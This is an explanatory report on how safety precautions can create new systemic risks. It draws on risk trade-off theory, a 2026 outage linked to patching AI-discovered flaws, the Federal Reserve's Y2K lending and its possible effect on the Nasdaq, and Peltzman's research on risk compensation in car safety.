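# How precautions against AI failures can create new systemic risks

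## What does it mean for a precaution to create a new risk?

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went offline. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, traced the outage to security patching. According to their report, AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and some systems did "not come back up" after being patched. The patches were a precaution against intruders, but by Clayton's account they caused the outage, and officials know of no intrusion into the network.

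Writers on regulation call such a case a risk trade-off. The *target risk* is the failure that the precaution is meant to prevent, here a break-in through PHP. A *countervailing risk* is one that the precaution creates or increases, here an outage. Graham and Wiener defined both terms for health and environmental policy in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), but doctors have known about the problem for much longer. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener cites a Harvard review of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care). The care itself caused an injury in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 14% of those injuries were fatal. Doctors treat this as a reason to manage side effects, and Wiener wants regulators to do the same.

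Some countervailing risks follow directly from the precaution. Workers who strip asbestos out of a school, for example, stir up fibres that would otherwise have stayed in the walls. Others are *second-order effects*, which arise because people, firms or states respond to the precaution. When the US government tightened fuel-economy standards, opponents argued in court that large cars would cost more and that buyers would move to smaller, less safe ones. Rascoff and Revesz discuss both cases in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* and observe that the link between precaution and harm is weaker where other events come between them. That makes second-order effects hard to prove and easy to overlook. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) remarks that writing on AI risk often neglects them.

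A *systemic risk* is the risk that a failure will spread through a whole system instead of staying with one firm or user. A precaution can make each firm safer and still raise systemic risk, for example if every firm depends on the same safeguard.

### Four types of risk trade-off

Graham and Wiener sort trade-offs by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it affects the same people. The examples below come from Wiener and from Rascoff and Revesz. Wiener uses such cases to show how common the pattern is, but does not vouch for each one and suspects that some such claims are exaggerated.

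| | The same people bear the new risk | Other people bear it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, over fears of cancer, moves consumers to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer | *Transfer*: airbags save adults in crashes and kill some children |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: a flame retardant in children's pyjamas prevents burns and raises the risk of cancer | *Transformation*: police chase a suspect to prevent crime and hit a bystander |

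Labels on AI-generated images are an example of offset, because they can both reduce and increase the same harm, being misled, for the same people. European Union law requires large platforms and AI providers to disclose such images, partly to protect users from misinformation. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested labels on 1,354 people, who judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. The researchers attributed the second effect to overreliance on the labels. Whether labels help on balance depends on the feed, and they help less when more of the false posts use human-made images.

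Patching is a case of substitution, since a network's users exchange some risk of intrusion for some risk of an outage. It is uncertain how often patching caused outages in November 2026. The NSA spoke only of "scheduled routine maintenance", although CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources besides Clayton for the PHP explanation. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within the same week, but the evidence that patching caused them is thinner. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays anonymous accounts of private talks with members of Congress, while officials maintain that the failures were unconnected. The pressure to patch is easier to document. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170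 a year earlier. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but still called it vital.

A precaution can transfer a risk by exposing different people to the same harm. For example, if a country forbids road tests of an accident-prone self-driving system and the company moves its tests abroad, the same crashes threaten other pedestrians. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) identifies this kind of move to less-regulated jurisdictions as a danger of overregulation. Whether a risk has been transferred depends on where the harm occurs, not where the developer is based. A chatbot whose developer has moved abroad may still reach users at home over the internet. The same population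 then faces the original risk again, which is an offset in Graham and Wiener's sense.

Controls on computing power could transform one kind of risk into another. To prevent dangerous uses of AI, governments can track or restrict the specialised chips that developers need for the most capable systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) generally favours such controls but warns that a state could use the same powers to infringe civil liberties or entrench an authoritarian government. The harm would then be a loss of privacy or freedom, and it could fall on people whom the dangerous AI would never have affected. The paper's remedies include excluding consumer hardware as far as possible and using monitoring methods that preserve privacy.

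Graham and Wiener use "offset" for a type of trade-off. In research on safety behaviour, it means the share of a precaution's expected benefit that is lost because behaviour changes. From here on, *offset* means only that share.

### Counting the harm on both sides

Whether a countervailing risk matters enough to condemn a precaution is a question of arithmetic. Suppose that a system can fail in two ways, A and B, and that B does four times as much harm as A. Set the harm of A at 1. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance of A from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance of B from 1% to 3%. Expected harm is each chance multiplied by its harm, added up:

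- before the measure: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.14
- after the measure: 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.16

Counting both failures, the measure has made things slightly worse, though an evaluator who looked only at A would report that it had cut failures by 60%. The gain on A is 0.06, and each percentage-point rise in B adds 0.04 of harm, so a rise of 1.5 points, to 2.5%, cancels the gain. The result depends just as much on the judgement that B is four times as bad as A. If B were three times as bad, the break-even point would be 3%.

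Distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 2.5% one takes thousands of observations, which nobody has for a rare failure of a new technology. An honest estimate of a precaution's effect will therefore often be a range that includes both net benefit and net harm.

The sum must also include good side effects, which Rascoff and Revesz say this style of analysis leaves out. One of their examples is limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which reduced air pollution as intended and also deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Suppose the measure above also lowers the chance of a third failure, C, from 2% to 1%, and that C does three times as much harm as A. With C included, the measure lowers total expected harm from 0.20 to 0.19, so it is worth adopting after all. A critic who looks for countervailing risks but not for good side effects will reject too many precautions.

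A precaution can reduce total harm while increasing the harm to one group. Wiener cites US government figures showing that, up to 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have spared some of the children but saved fewer adults. Wiener prefers a "smart" airbag that protects both groups better instead of shifting risk from one to the other.

### Partial offset, full offset and backfire

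The offset measures how much of a precaution's expected benefit is lost because people change their behavior in response. Suppose a factory has 100 accidents a year, and engineers expect a new machine guard to prevent 40 of them if everyone works as before. Once it is installed, workers feel safer and speed up.

If accidents fall to 70, the guard has prevented 30 instead of the expected 40, a partial offset of 25%. If accidents stay at 100, the guard has prevented none, and the offset is full, or 100%. If they rise to 110, there are 50 more accidents than expected, which is 125% of the expected benefit of 40, so the offset is 125%. Only this last case is a *backfire*, an offset above 100%, in which the precaution leaves people less safe than before.

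The difference matters because people often argue against all kinds of safety rules by predicting that they will backfire, and the evidence for those predictions often concerns partial offset. With an offset of 25%, the guard still prevents 30 accidents a year instead of the forecast 40. The measure can also be wrong because it relies on that forecast. If the engineers overestimated the guard, accidents will fall by less than 40 even though nobody has changed how they work.

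A precaution can also do net harm without an offset. In the calculation with A and B, the added harm from B is 133% of the gain on A. This is a backfire if changed behaviour caused the whole rise in B. If the precaution caused the rise directly, as a faulty patch causes an outage, it still does net harm, but the offset is zero.

### Why accidents and misuse are too narrow a view

People often divide AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, in which they examine how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how existing incentives shape the technology. Their historical example is the European railway network before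 the First World War. In one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

In their AI example, a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, and commentators first blamed its computer vision. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The safeguard worked technically, but the incentives around it gave people a reason to disable it.

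The same blind spot affects judgements about AI safety measures. A company that tests its model for accidents and misuse learns about that model. If its strict rules drive customers to a laxer rival, or a thousand other firms install the same filter with the same defect, the model still passes its tests because they don't measure the added risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

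*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) goes much further, arguing that AI regulation tends to displace harm instead of eliminating it, because firms redesign their products and organisation around the categories in the rules. The paper describes plausible mechanisms but measures none of them, so it cannot show that displacement usually cancels the benefit. By contrast, the 272 specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected cost-effective mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks they considered, including the centralisation of power and competition between developers. However, calling a mitigation "cost-effective" already partly assumes that it does more good than harm. Wiener thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, but concedes that nobody can observe what would have happened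 without it. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, puts the chance that AI safety work as a whole has done net good so far at only perhaps 60%, and treats even that figure as tentative.

### Four routes from precaution to new risk

One way a precaution can create a new risk is by changing people's behaviour. *Risk compensation*, also called the Peltzman effect after the economist Sam Peltzman, means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely, and an AI company with better safety techniques may release a more powerful model than it otherwise would. Researchers can look for the effect in decades of road accident records, but they have very little comparable data on AI companies.

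Common failure can occur even if nobody's attitude to risk changes. When many organisations adopt the same safeguard, or install the same fix in the same week, one defect can affect them all at once. A central institution's precautions can also affect a whole system at once, as the Federal Reserve's 1999 measures against the year 2000 computer bug did in financial markets.

Rules can also change who develops and uses AI. *Displacement* is the movement of a risky activity to people, places or methods that a rule does not cover. For example, many proposed AI rules apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models. If such rules make those companies' products more expensive or more restricted, some users may switch to *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which no company can then recall. *Concentration* is the shift of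 control over the technology to fewer companies, which happens if only the largest firms can afford to comply and smaller ones leave the field. A single rule could cause both displacement and concentration.

*Moral hazard* means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. It resembles risk compensation, but the precaution that causes it protects the decision-maker's finances and may not reduce the danger itself. An AI developer with generous liability insurance, or with good reason to expect a government rescue, is no less likely to cause a disaster than before, but it would pay less if one happened, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention.

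## What did the Federal Reserve's Y2K preparations do to financial markets?

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year and so might read 2000 as 1900. In a bank, such a program could miscalculate interest, lose trades or lock customers out of their accounts. As a precaution, the Federal Reserve ("the Fed"), the central bank of the United States, checked about 90 million lines of its own code and had to correct roughly a tenth of them, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States*, a case study of one of the Fed's Y2K lending schemes.

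However, no firm could be sure that everyone else's computers would work, so many trading firms planned to stay out of the markets around 1 January 2000. Their absence threatened to leave other firms unable to borrow, and the Fed promised to lend in response. Critics then accused the Fed of inflating the price of technology shares with its loans. There is good evidence that the danger to lending was real and reasonable evidence that the Fed's promises reduced it. The evidence that its loans contributed to the boom in shares is much weaker.

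### How caution threatened to dry up the markets

Peter Fisher managed the Fed's dealings in financial markets from its New York branch. In *Money Market and the Century Date Change*, a speech given on 1 December, Fisher (1999) focused on how people would behave while they did not know whether the computers would work. He had seen traders move from denial to extreme risk aversion, and later recognise that abnormal behaviour before the date was at least as likely to cause trouble as the date itself. Risk aversion prevailed in the spring of 1999, when the common view was that a firm could best protect itself by trading as little as possible around the new year.

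Staying out of the markets made sense for any one firm. As Drossos and Hilton explained in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change* (2000), a bank could test its own systems but could not judge those of its trading partners. But if most firms stayed away at once, anyone who needed to borrow or sell would find few lenders or buyers, and even a small shock could move prices sharply. Traders call this a loss of *liquidity*. Fisher feared "a self-fulfilling prophecy", in which firms expected markets to be illiquid, withdrew, and so made them illiquid. The firms' target risk was a computer failure at a trading partner. The countervailing risk was a breakdown of lending, which could happen even if every computer worked. This risk was systemic because each withdrawal made borrowing harder for everyone else.

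Lenders were reluctant to make loans that ran past the end of 1999, and interest rates already reflected this in the summer. On 28 June, banks charged one another 0.14 percentage points more for a six-month loan than for a three-month loan. On 30 June, when new six-month loans first ran past the end of the year, the difference was 0.28 points. New three-month loans first did so on 29 September, and the gap between three-month and one-month rates jumped overnight from 0.13 to 0.68 points. Sundaresan and Wang (2006), who compiled these figures in *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets*, found much smaller movements at the end of September in the three previous years.

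One early rush for safety turned out to be useful. Many firms had planned to sell risky assets in October to make their year-end accounts look better. In July they began to expect higher interest rates, so they sold in August instead. Borrowing costs for riskier companies rose and traders grew more anxious, which led to more sales. Fisher later judged the episode "fortuitous", because firms that had already reduced their exposure were free to trade and lend in the last quarter.

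### Reserves and repos

Commercial banks keep accounts at the Fed, and economists call the balances *reserves*. Banks use reserves to pay one another and must hold a certain amount on average over each two-week period. A bank that runs short can borrow overnight from a bank with a surplus, at an interest rate called the *federal funds rate*. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's monetary policy, chooses a target for this rate. Traders at the New York Fed then adjust the total quantity of reserves to keep the rate near the target, since the rate rises when reserves are scarce and falls when they are plentiful.

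The traders' usual tool is the *repurchase agreement*, or repo. The Fed buys bonds from a dealer, who agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. In effect, the Fed lends the dealer money with the bonds as collateral. The Fed's payment adds reserves to the account of the dealer's bank, and those reserves disappear when the dealer repays the money. Dealers also finance their large stocks of bonds through overnight repos with private investors. If those investors had stopped lending at the end of 1999, dealers would have had to pay very high rates or default.

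When a bank orders banknotes, the Fed debits the bank's reserve account, as the St. Louis Fed's *Meeting the Y2K Demand for Base Money* (1999) explains. A rush for cash would therefore drain reserves and push the federal funds rate above its target unless the Fed added new reserves. To add them, the Fed needed dealers willing to enter into repos, but many dealers were planning to do less business at the same time.

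### What the Fed offered

From 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000, the Special Liquidity Facility let banks in sound condition borrow from the Fed against collateral at 1.5 percentage points above the target rate, without first showing that they had looked for money elsewhere. About 70% of the comments on the draft rules asked for a smaller surcharge. The Fed refused because it wanted banks to still have a reason to arrange private funding in advance.

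The Fed dropped its draft plan to exclude banks with too little capital from the lending scheme after several commenters warned that turning such a bank away could alarm the public and cause the withdrawals that everyone feared. It left the decision to its regional branches instead. Loans under the scheme peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December.

The facility did little for bond dealers, because they could not borrow from it directly and banks would not promise to pass the money on. The Fed created the *Standby Financing Facility* to sell dealers options to borrow overnight from the Fed by repo on a given day, again at 1.5 percentage points above the target rate. In seven auctions between 20 October and 1 December, the New York Fed sold options on $114 billion of repos for the week beginning 23 December, $223 billion for the week of the new year and $144 billion for the week after that.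 The total was $481 billion, although dealers could not have borrowed more than $223 billion on any one day. They paid about $6 million for all the options.

Fisher compared the options to "flood insurance" and hoped that they would expire worthless. Private repo rates never came near the level at which borrowing from the Fed would have saved dealers money, and dealers let all the options expire.

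The last options expired on 12 January 2000. The summary table in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *United States* case study of the options gives 1 December 2000, almost certainly in error. The study's text gives the January date, and the last auction was on 1 December 1999. Federal Reserve records also show that the FOMC let the authority to sell such options lapse effective 1 February 2000.

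The Fed also raised the maximum length of its ordinary repos from 60 to 90 days, so that from October it could make loans that ran past the new year. By 1 December it had $37 billion of these longer repos outstanding. It began to accept mortgage-backed securities (bonds backed by home loans) as collateral, which made dealers less likely to run out of bonds to pledge and left more government bonds in the market for investors who wanted a safe asset. After the collateral change, dealers offered to borrow about seven times as much as the Fed wanted to lend, up from a typical four times. The Fed also let clearing banks hold the collateral, which allowed dealers to swap one bond for another from day to day.

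The New York Fed had considered how its precaution might go wrong. If many dealers used their options on the same morning, the new reserves could push the federal funds rate far below its target, and the Fed might not find enough dealers willing to help it drain the surplus. Drossos and Hilton report that officials thought this unlikely and expected it to do far less harm than a breakdown in lending would.

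### Did the promises keep the markets open?

US lending markets worked normally over the new year, but they might have done so without the Fed's preparations. Sundaresan and Wang tried to measure how the options affected the market for US government bonds, known as Treasuries. Investors accept a slightly lower yield on the newest Treasury notes than on similar older ones because the newest are easier to sell. This difference in yield, called a *liquidity premium*, tends to grow when investors worry about being able to raise cash.

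A standard formula converts the price dealers paid for each option into an *implied volatility*, a measure of how widely the buyers seemed to expect repo rates to swing. In the first auction, the implied volatility for the week of the new year was 2.49 times the figure for the week before. In the last auction, it was 1.70 times. Repo rates are always more volatile around the end of a quarter, and the comparable ratio during the 1990s was about 2.03. Dealers seem to have begun the autumn expecting an unusually rough year-end and finished it expecting an unusually calm one.

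Finally, Sundaresan and Wang compared this ratio with the liquidity premium on five-year and ten-year notes, using daily data from January 1999 to January 2000. They controlled for the supply of new notes, the time until the next Treasury auction and the interest rates on short-term company debt. A fall of 1 in the ratio was associated with a fall of 4.71 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the premium. The ratio actually fell by 0.79, which corresponds to a fall of about 3.7 basis points in the premium. They found a relationship in the same direction when they replaced the ratio with a measure of how eagerly dealers bid for the options.

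The correlation is strong, but it does not show how much the Fed contributed. Sundaresan and Wang had option prices for only seven days. They filled in the days between auctions with straight lines and assumed no change before the first auction or after the last. Their ratio therefore declines mainly in November, and anything else that reassured investors in those weeks would look like an effect of the options. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2000) identifies one such influence, attributing the fall in year-end borrowing costs after late October to growing confidence that the computers were ready as well as to the central banks' promises.

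Drossos and Hilton, who worked at the New York Fed, concede that nobody can establish conclusively how much the options achieved, but they note that year-end borrowing costs fell when the Fed published the details of the scheme, again after the early auctions, and again when it added more auctions. Many dealers also told the Fed that the options had eased their worries. However, the options offered nothing to lenders in the market where companies borrowed without collateral. The extra interest those companies paid on one-month loans, compared with the government, rose from 0.32 percentage points on 30 November to 1.16 on 27 December.

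Events in Japan suggest that the danger was real. Trading in the repo market for government bonds began to dry up in early December because of the date change, and the problem lasted into January. The cost of borrowing yen over the new year rose sharply in late December, until the Bank of Japan supplied banks with huge sums and brought short-term rates back to almost zero.

### Did the Fed's loans feed the Nasdaq bubble?

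The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, rose 86% in 1999. Most of that gain came in November and December, while the Fed was lending heavily to prepare for Y2K. The index peaked on 10 March 2000 and then crashed.

On 20 December 1999 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some analysts thought Fed policy was helping to raise share prices. According to the *Journal*'s figures, as reproduced by Investment Executive, a Canadian trade paper, bank loans for buying or holding securities had grown by $28.1 billion, or 24.5%, since the beginning of November. M3, the broadest official measure of the money supply, had grown at an annual rate of about 18% in November, compared with 5.7% in the first half of the year. In January 2000 Investment Executive summarised a stronger version of the charge from *Grant's Interest Rate Observer*, a financial newsletter. The newsletter said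 the Fed's balance sheet had expanded at an annual rate of 19.7% over 1999, which pushed $100 billion of new credit into the market.

Twenty years later, the investment analyst Jim Bianco revived the argument in MishTalk's *Jim Bianco Says This Is QE, Like Y2K*. He noted that the Fed had almost $100 billion of repos outstanding in late December 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, and that the Nasdaq rose sharply when the Special Liquidity Facility opened and fell by 25% in the week after it closed. Bianco accepts that no single factor can explain share prices, but he thinks money from the Fed tends to flow into whichever market is doing best.

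The main objection is that most of this money replaced reserves that were draining away. Imagine a banking system with a single bank, which has $30 of reserves and $5 of notes in its vault. It orders $10 of extra notes in case customers want cash at the new year, and the Fed then lends it $10 by repo. (In reality the Fed lends to a dealer and the reserves arrive at the dealer's bank.)

| | Bank's reserves | Notes in its vault | Its debt to the Fed | Fed's balance sheet |
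|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $30 | $5 | $0 | $35 |
| The bank orders $10 of notes | $20 | $15 | $0 | $35 |
| The Fed lends $10 by repo | $30 | $15 | $10 | $45 |
| In January the notes go back and the bank repays the loan | $30 | $5 | $0 | $35 |

The repo adds $10 of central bank credit to the Fed's balance sheet, but the bank still has the $30 of reserves it started with. The additional $10 is held as notes in its vault, and the bank owes the Fed the same amount. If a customer withdraws the notes, she gives up a $10 deposit and has no more to spend than before. Without the repo, the bank would have had only $20 of reserves. In a system with many banks, competition for scarce reserves would have driven the federal funds rate above its target, and the Fed would have tightened credit by accident.

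Banks began stocking up on notes in autumn 1999, partly because they doubted that armoured vans could deliver everything in December. The St. Louis Fed's *U.S. Financial Data* (1999) shows that their vault cash in November was 17.7% higher than a year earlier, after growth of only 0.5% in the previous year. Most of it exceeded what the rules required banks to hold, and the money supply measures M1 and M2 had not accelerated as the notes and reserves issued by the Fed had. By the beginning of January, vault cash was about $38 billion higher than a year before, and banks soon returned the excess to the Fed.

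That leaves much of the $100 billion to explain. Some of it replaced reserves lost when the public took out more notes and when the US Treasury and foreign central banks moved money into their own accounts at the Fed. Some was ordinary growth, since the public's holdings of notes had risen by 8.4% even in the year to November 1998. Precautions also explain part of the jump in M3, because companies put spare money into money market funds and banks issued large deposits to pay for their vault cash. But banks were also raising money to fund strong growth in loans, so not all of the increase was idle.

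If the Fed had supplied more reserves than banks wanted, the federal funds rate would have dropped. But the rate averaged close to the 5.5% target between the FOMC's meetings of 16 November and 21 December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1999). It slipped slightly below the target in the days around the new year, and repo rates fell further. This suggests that the Fed supplied more than banks wanted at the very end, but by then most of the Nasdaq's rise for the year was over.

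The timing that impressed Bianco is also less exact than it looks. He dates the opening of the Special Liquidity Facility to 7 October, but it opened on 1 October. The Nasdaq kept rising for two months after the banks' surplus cash started to flow back, and it peaked four weeks before the facility closed. The facility also never had more than $1.2 billion of loans outstanding, far too little to move the American stock market.

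The growth in loans for securities is the critics' best evidence, since it shows borrowed money going into financial markets while prices climbed. But these loans usually go to dealers, who may use them to finance bonds instead of shares. When the Fed targets an interest rate, it supplies whatever reserves banks need at that rate, including any needed for increased lending. If credit was too cheap in late 1999, the 5.5% target was the cause, and the Fed would have had to supply those reserves even without Y2K.

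The Fed's promises could still have affected shares by making investors more confident. Fisher wanted dealers to feel safe enough to keep trading, and investors who no longer feared a cash shortage at the new year may have bought riskier shares. This would be risk compensation, and the $10 example doesn't apply to it. But part of any such effect would only have reversed the fear that Y2K had caused. General relief also doesn't explain share prices well. More than half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost value during 1999. By mid-February 2000, the Dow Jones index of leading companies had fallen almost 10% since the new year, while the Nasdaq had risen 8%.

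Sundaresan and Wang studied Treasury notes, not shares. Neither Bianco's article nor *Investment Executive*'s summary of *Grant's* statistically estimates the effect on share prices. A test could examine whether technology shares rose more than usual on the days when the Fed announced its measures or published the auction results. Without such evidence, the case against the loans rests on their timing and on a balance sheet that critics have misread. A small effect on the Nasdaq remains possible.

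### The decision of 21 December 1999

The Fed also put off raising interest rates as a precaution, and this is more likely to have helped the bubble grow. It had raised its target rate in June, August and November to restrain a fast-growing economy, but on 21 December the FOMC left the rate at 5.5%. The Federal Reserve (1999) announced that it was still concerned about inflation, but that policy over the following weeks must focus on "ensuring a smooth transition into the Year 2000". According to the minutes, members did not want to unsettle the markets or cast doubt on the Fed's readiness to lend, and they saw "little cost" in waiting until their meeting in early February.

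Investors had expected the Fed to hold its rate, but it surprised them by giving no hint of an increase to come, when most economists had predicted one. The Nasdaq rose by almost 3.4% that day. In CNNfn's *Fed steady as Y2K looms* (1999), the bond specialist Anthony Crescenzi called the decision "an implicit rate cut". A J.P. Morgan trader quoted in CNNfn's *Nasdaq surges post-Fed* (1999) thought that without Y2K the Fed would probably have raised its rate, or at least warned of a rise. The Irish Times' *Fed opts to leave US rates unchanged* reported that most economists agreed that Y2K had probably prevented a rise.

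Calling the Fed's decision on 21 December a "rate cut" overstates what happened. The yield on 30-year government bonds rose that day to its highest level in two years because investors still expected an increase in February, and on 2 February the Fed raised its target to 5.75%. If it had done so in December, borrowing $1 million overnight throughout the six weeks in between would have cost about $300 more in interest. By comparison, $1 million of shares that followed the Nasdaq would have gained $34,000 on 21 December alone. The saving in interest is far too small to explain that rise. If the decision moved shares, it did so by changing what investors expected of the Fed, and one day's trading is not enough to separate that effect from the momentum of an index that had set a record the day before.

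The committee knew that shares might be overpriced. MishTalk's blog post *Bubble Talk at the FED* reproduces parts of the meeting's transcript. In them, the Fed economist Mike Prell described a newly listed company whose shares had gained about 700% on their first day, and wondered whether the mood was coming to resemble the South Sea Bubble, the British share mania of 1720. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, blamed the economy's imbalances largely on spending by people who felt richer, but he wanted to tell the markets that the Fed would do nothing before the end of the year.

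The Fed therefore accepted a known risk, a few more weeks of easy credit in an overheated market, to avoid a disturbance at the new year. The delay probably had only a modest effect. The Nasdaq kept rising for more than five weeks after the February rate increase, so the same increase in December probably would not have stopped it.

### How Canada and Britain compare

The central banks of Canada and Britain took similar steps. The Bank of Canada ran its own Special Liquidity Facility from 1 November 1999 to 31 March 2000, charging 1.25 percentage points above its official lending rate, and widened the range of collateral it accepted. The Bank of England also accepted more kinds of collateral, allowed repos of up to 90 days, and issued special Treasury bills that matured on 31 December 1999. Sundaresan and Wang knew of no central bank except the Fed that sold options.

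Share prices rose sharply in industrial countries on average in 1999, which counts against any explanation of the Nasdaq's rise that depends on the Fed's options. It does not rule out an effect of extra central bank lending, because several of these countries' central banks offered that too.

The comparison is more useful for judging the Fed's decision to hold rates in December. The Bank of England raised its rate four times in late 1999 and early 2000, by one percentage point in total, and the Bank of Canada raised its rate by a quarter of a point near the end of 1999 and again in early February. The Fed had raised its own target on 16 November, when its lending facility was already open, and it auctioned more options the next day. A central bank could thus prepare for a shortage of cash and raise interest rates at the same time. The Fed waited in December because it feared that any surprise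 so close to the new year might unsettle the markets, not because its lending measures required it to wait.

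## Do people take more risks when they are better protected?

Drivers sometimes take less care in safer cars, but most evidence suggests that this cancels less than half of the safety gain. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that it cancelled all of the gain. Later researchers found little sign that people drove less carefully when US states made seat belts compulsory, although taxi drivers and racing drivers seem to react more strongly to being better protected. With AI, it is harder to tell whether people become less careful because of a safeguard or because they trust the system itself.

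### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government ordered carmakers to fit new safety features. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such features. The engineers assumed that people would keep driving as they had before.

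Peltzman tested that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). As he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant found no benefit. In the example above, that would mean 120 people still died. The paper's abstract, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, describes the offsets as "virtually complete". That is about 100%, so even Peltzman's result falls short of a backfire.

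A death rate that fails to fall could just mean that the safety features did not work, but Peltzman also found evidence of a change in driving. In data over time, he saw signs that the rules had saved some car occupants while more pedestrians died and more non-fatal accidents happened. Seat belts cannot hurt pedestrians directly, so the extra pedestrian deaths suggest that people were driving less carefully. According to the abstract, however, this pattern did not appear in cross-sectional data, which compare different places at the same time.

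Peltzman explained the result by supposing that drivers trade safety for what he called "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. LibreTexts turns this idea into a small model, in which *x* is the risk of an accident, *y* is the intensity of driving and *S* is the safety of the car, with *y = S × x*. At any given risk, a car with twice the *S* therefore allows twice the driving intensity. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − *x*) × *y*, which rises with intensity and falls with risk.

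Replacing *y* with *S × x* gives *S × x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.5 whatever the value of *S*. In the old car, with *S* = 1, the driver accepts a 50% risk (unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple) and drives at intensity 0.5. In the safer car, with *S* = 2, the driver doubles the intensity to 1. This fully offsets the safety improvement, so the risk stays at 50% instead of falling to the 25% predicted by an engineer who expects the intensity to stay the same.

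That result depends on the formula for satisfaction, and another reasonable formula gives a different one. Suppose the driver wants to minimize the sum of accident risk and travel time, and travel time is 0.25 divided by intensity. In the old car, this driver also chooses an intensity of 0.5 and a risk of 50%. In the safer car, the best choice is an intensity of about 0.71, which gives a risk of about 35%. The risk falls by nearly 15 points instead of the 25 the engineer expected, so the driver's response offsets 41% of the expected reduction. Both drivers behave rationally and both speed up. Theory predicts that people may respond to protection, but we need data to find out by how much.

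Drivers can benefit from safety rules even if riskier driving fully offsets the protection, because driving faster saves time. The economist David Henderson recalls on Econlib that he raised this objection at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results. Peltzman was asking only whether the rules had achieved their goal of reducing deaths and injuries, and did not try to weigh all their costs and benefits.

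### Why later researchers doubted the result

Early critics challenged Peltzman's data. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) argued that Peltzman's death rates were too broad and that he had used poor stand-ins for things he could not measure directly. Broad rates mix deaths that have different causes. If more people take up motorcycling, for example, more will die outside cars even if every car driver becomes more careful. After accounting for which vehicles were involved and removing the distorting measures, Robertson used the same model to estimate that the rules had reduced deaths, and he found no effect on pedestrians.

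Two other studies found that the rules had saved lives, but differed on how much drivers had offset the benefit by taking more risks. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, although the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or none.

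Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to do it again. He also says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response, but Robertson denied that the evidence supported the theory at all. Their disagreement shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of variables when researchers have only one country's death rates to work with. Many other things changed on American roads in the same years, and researchers had no otherwise identical country without the rules for comparison.

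### What happened when states made seat belts compulsory

Seat belt laws offered a better test because states passed them at different times. New York's took effect first, in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had one. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It compared each state before and after its law and controlled for nationwide changes in each year.

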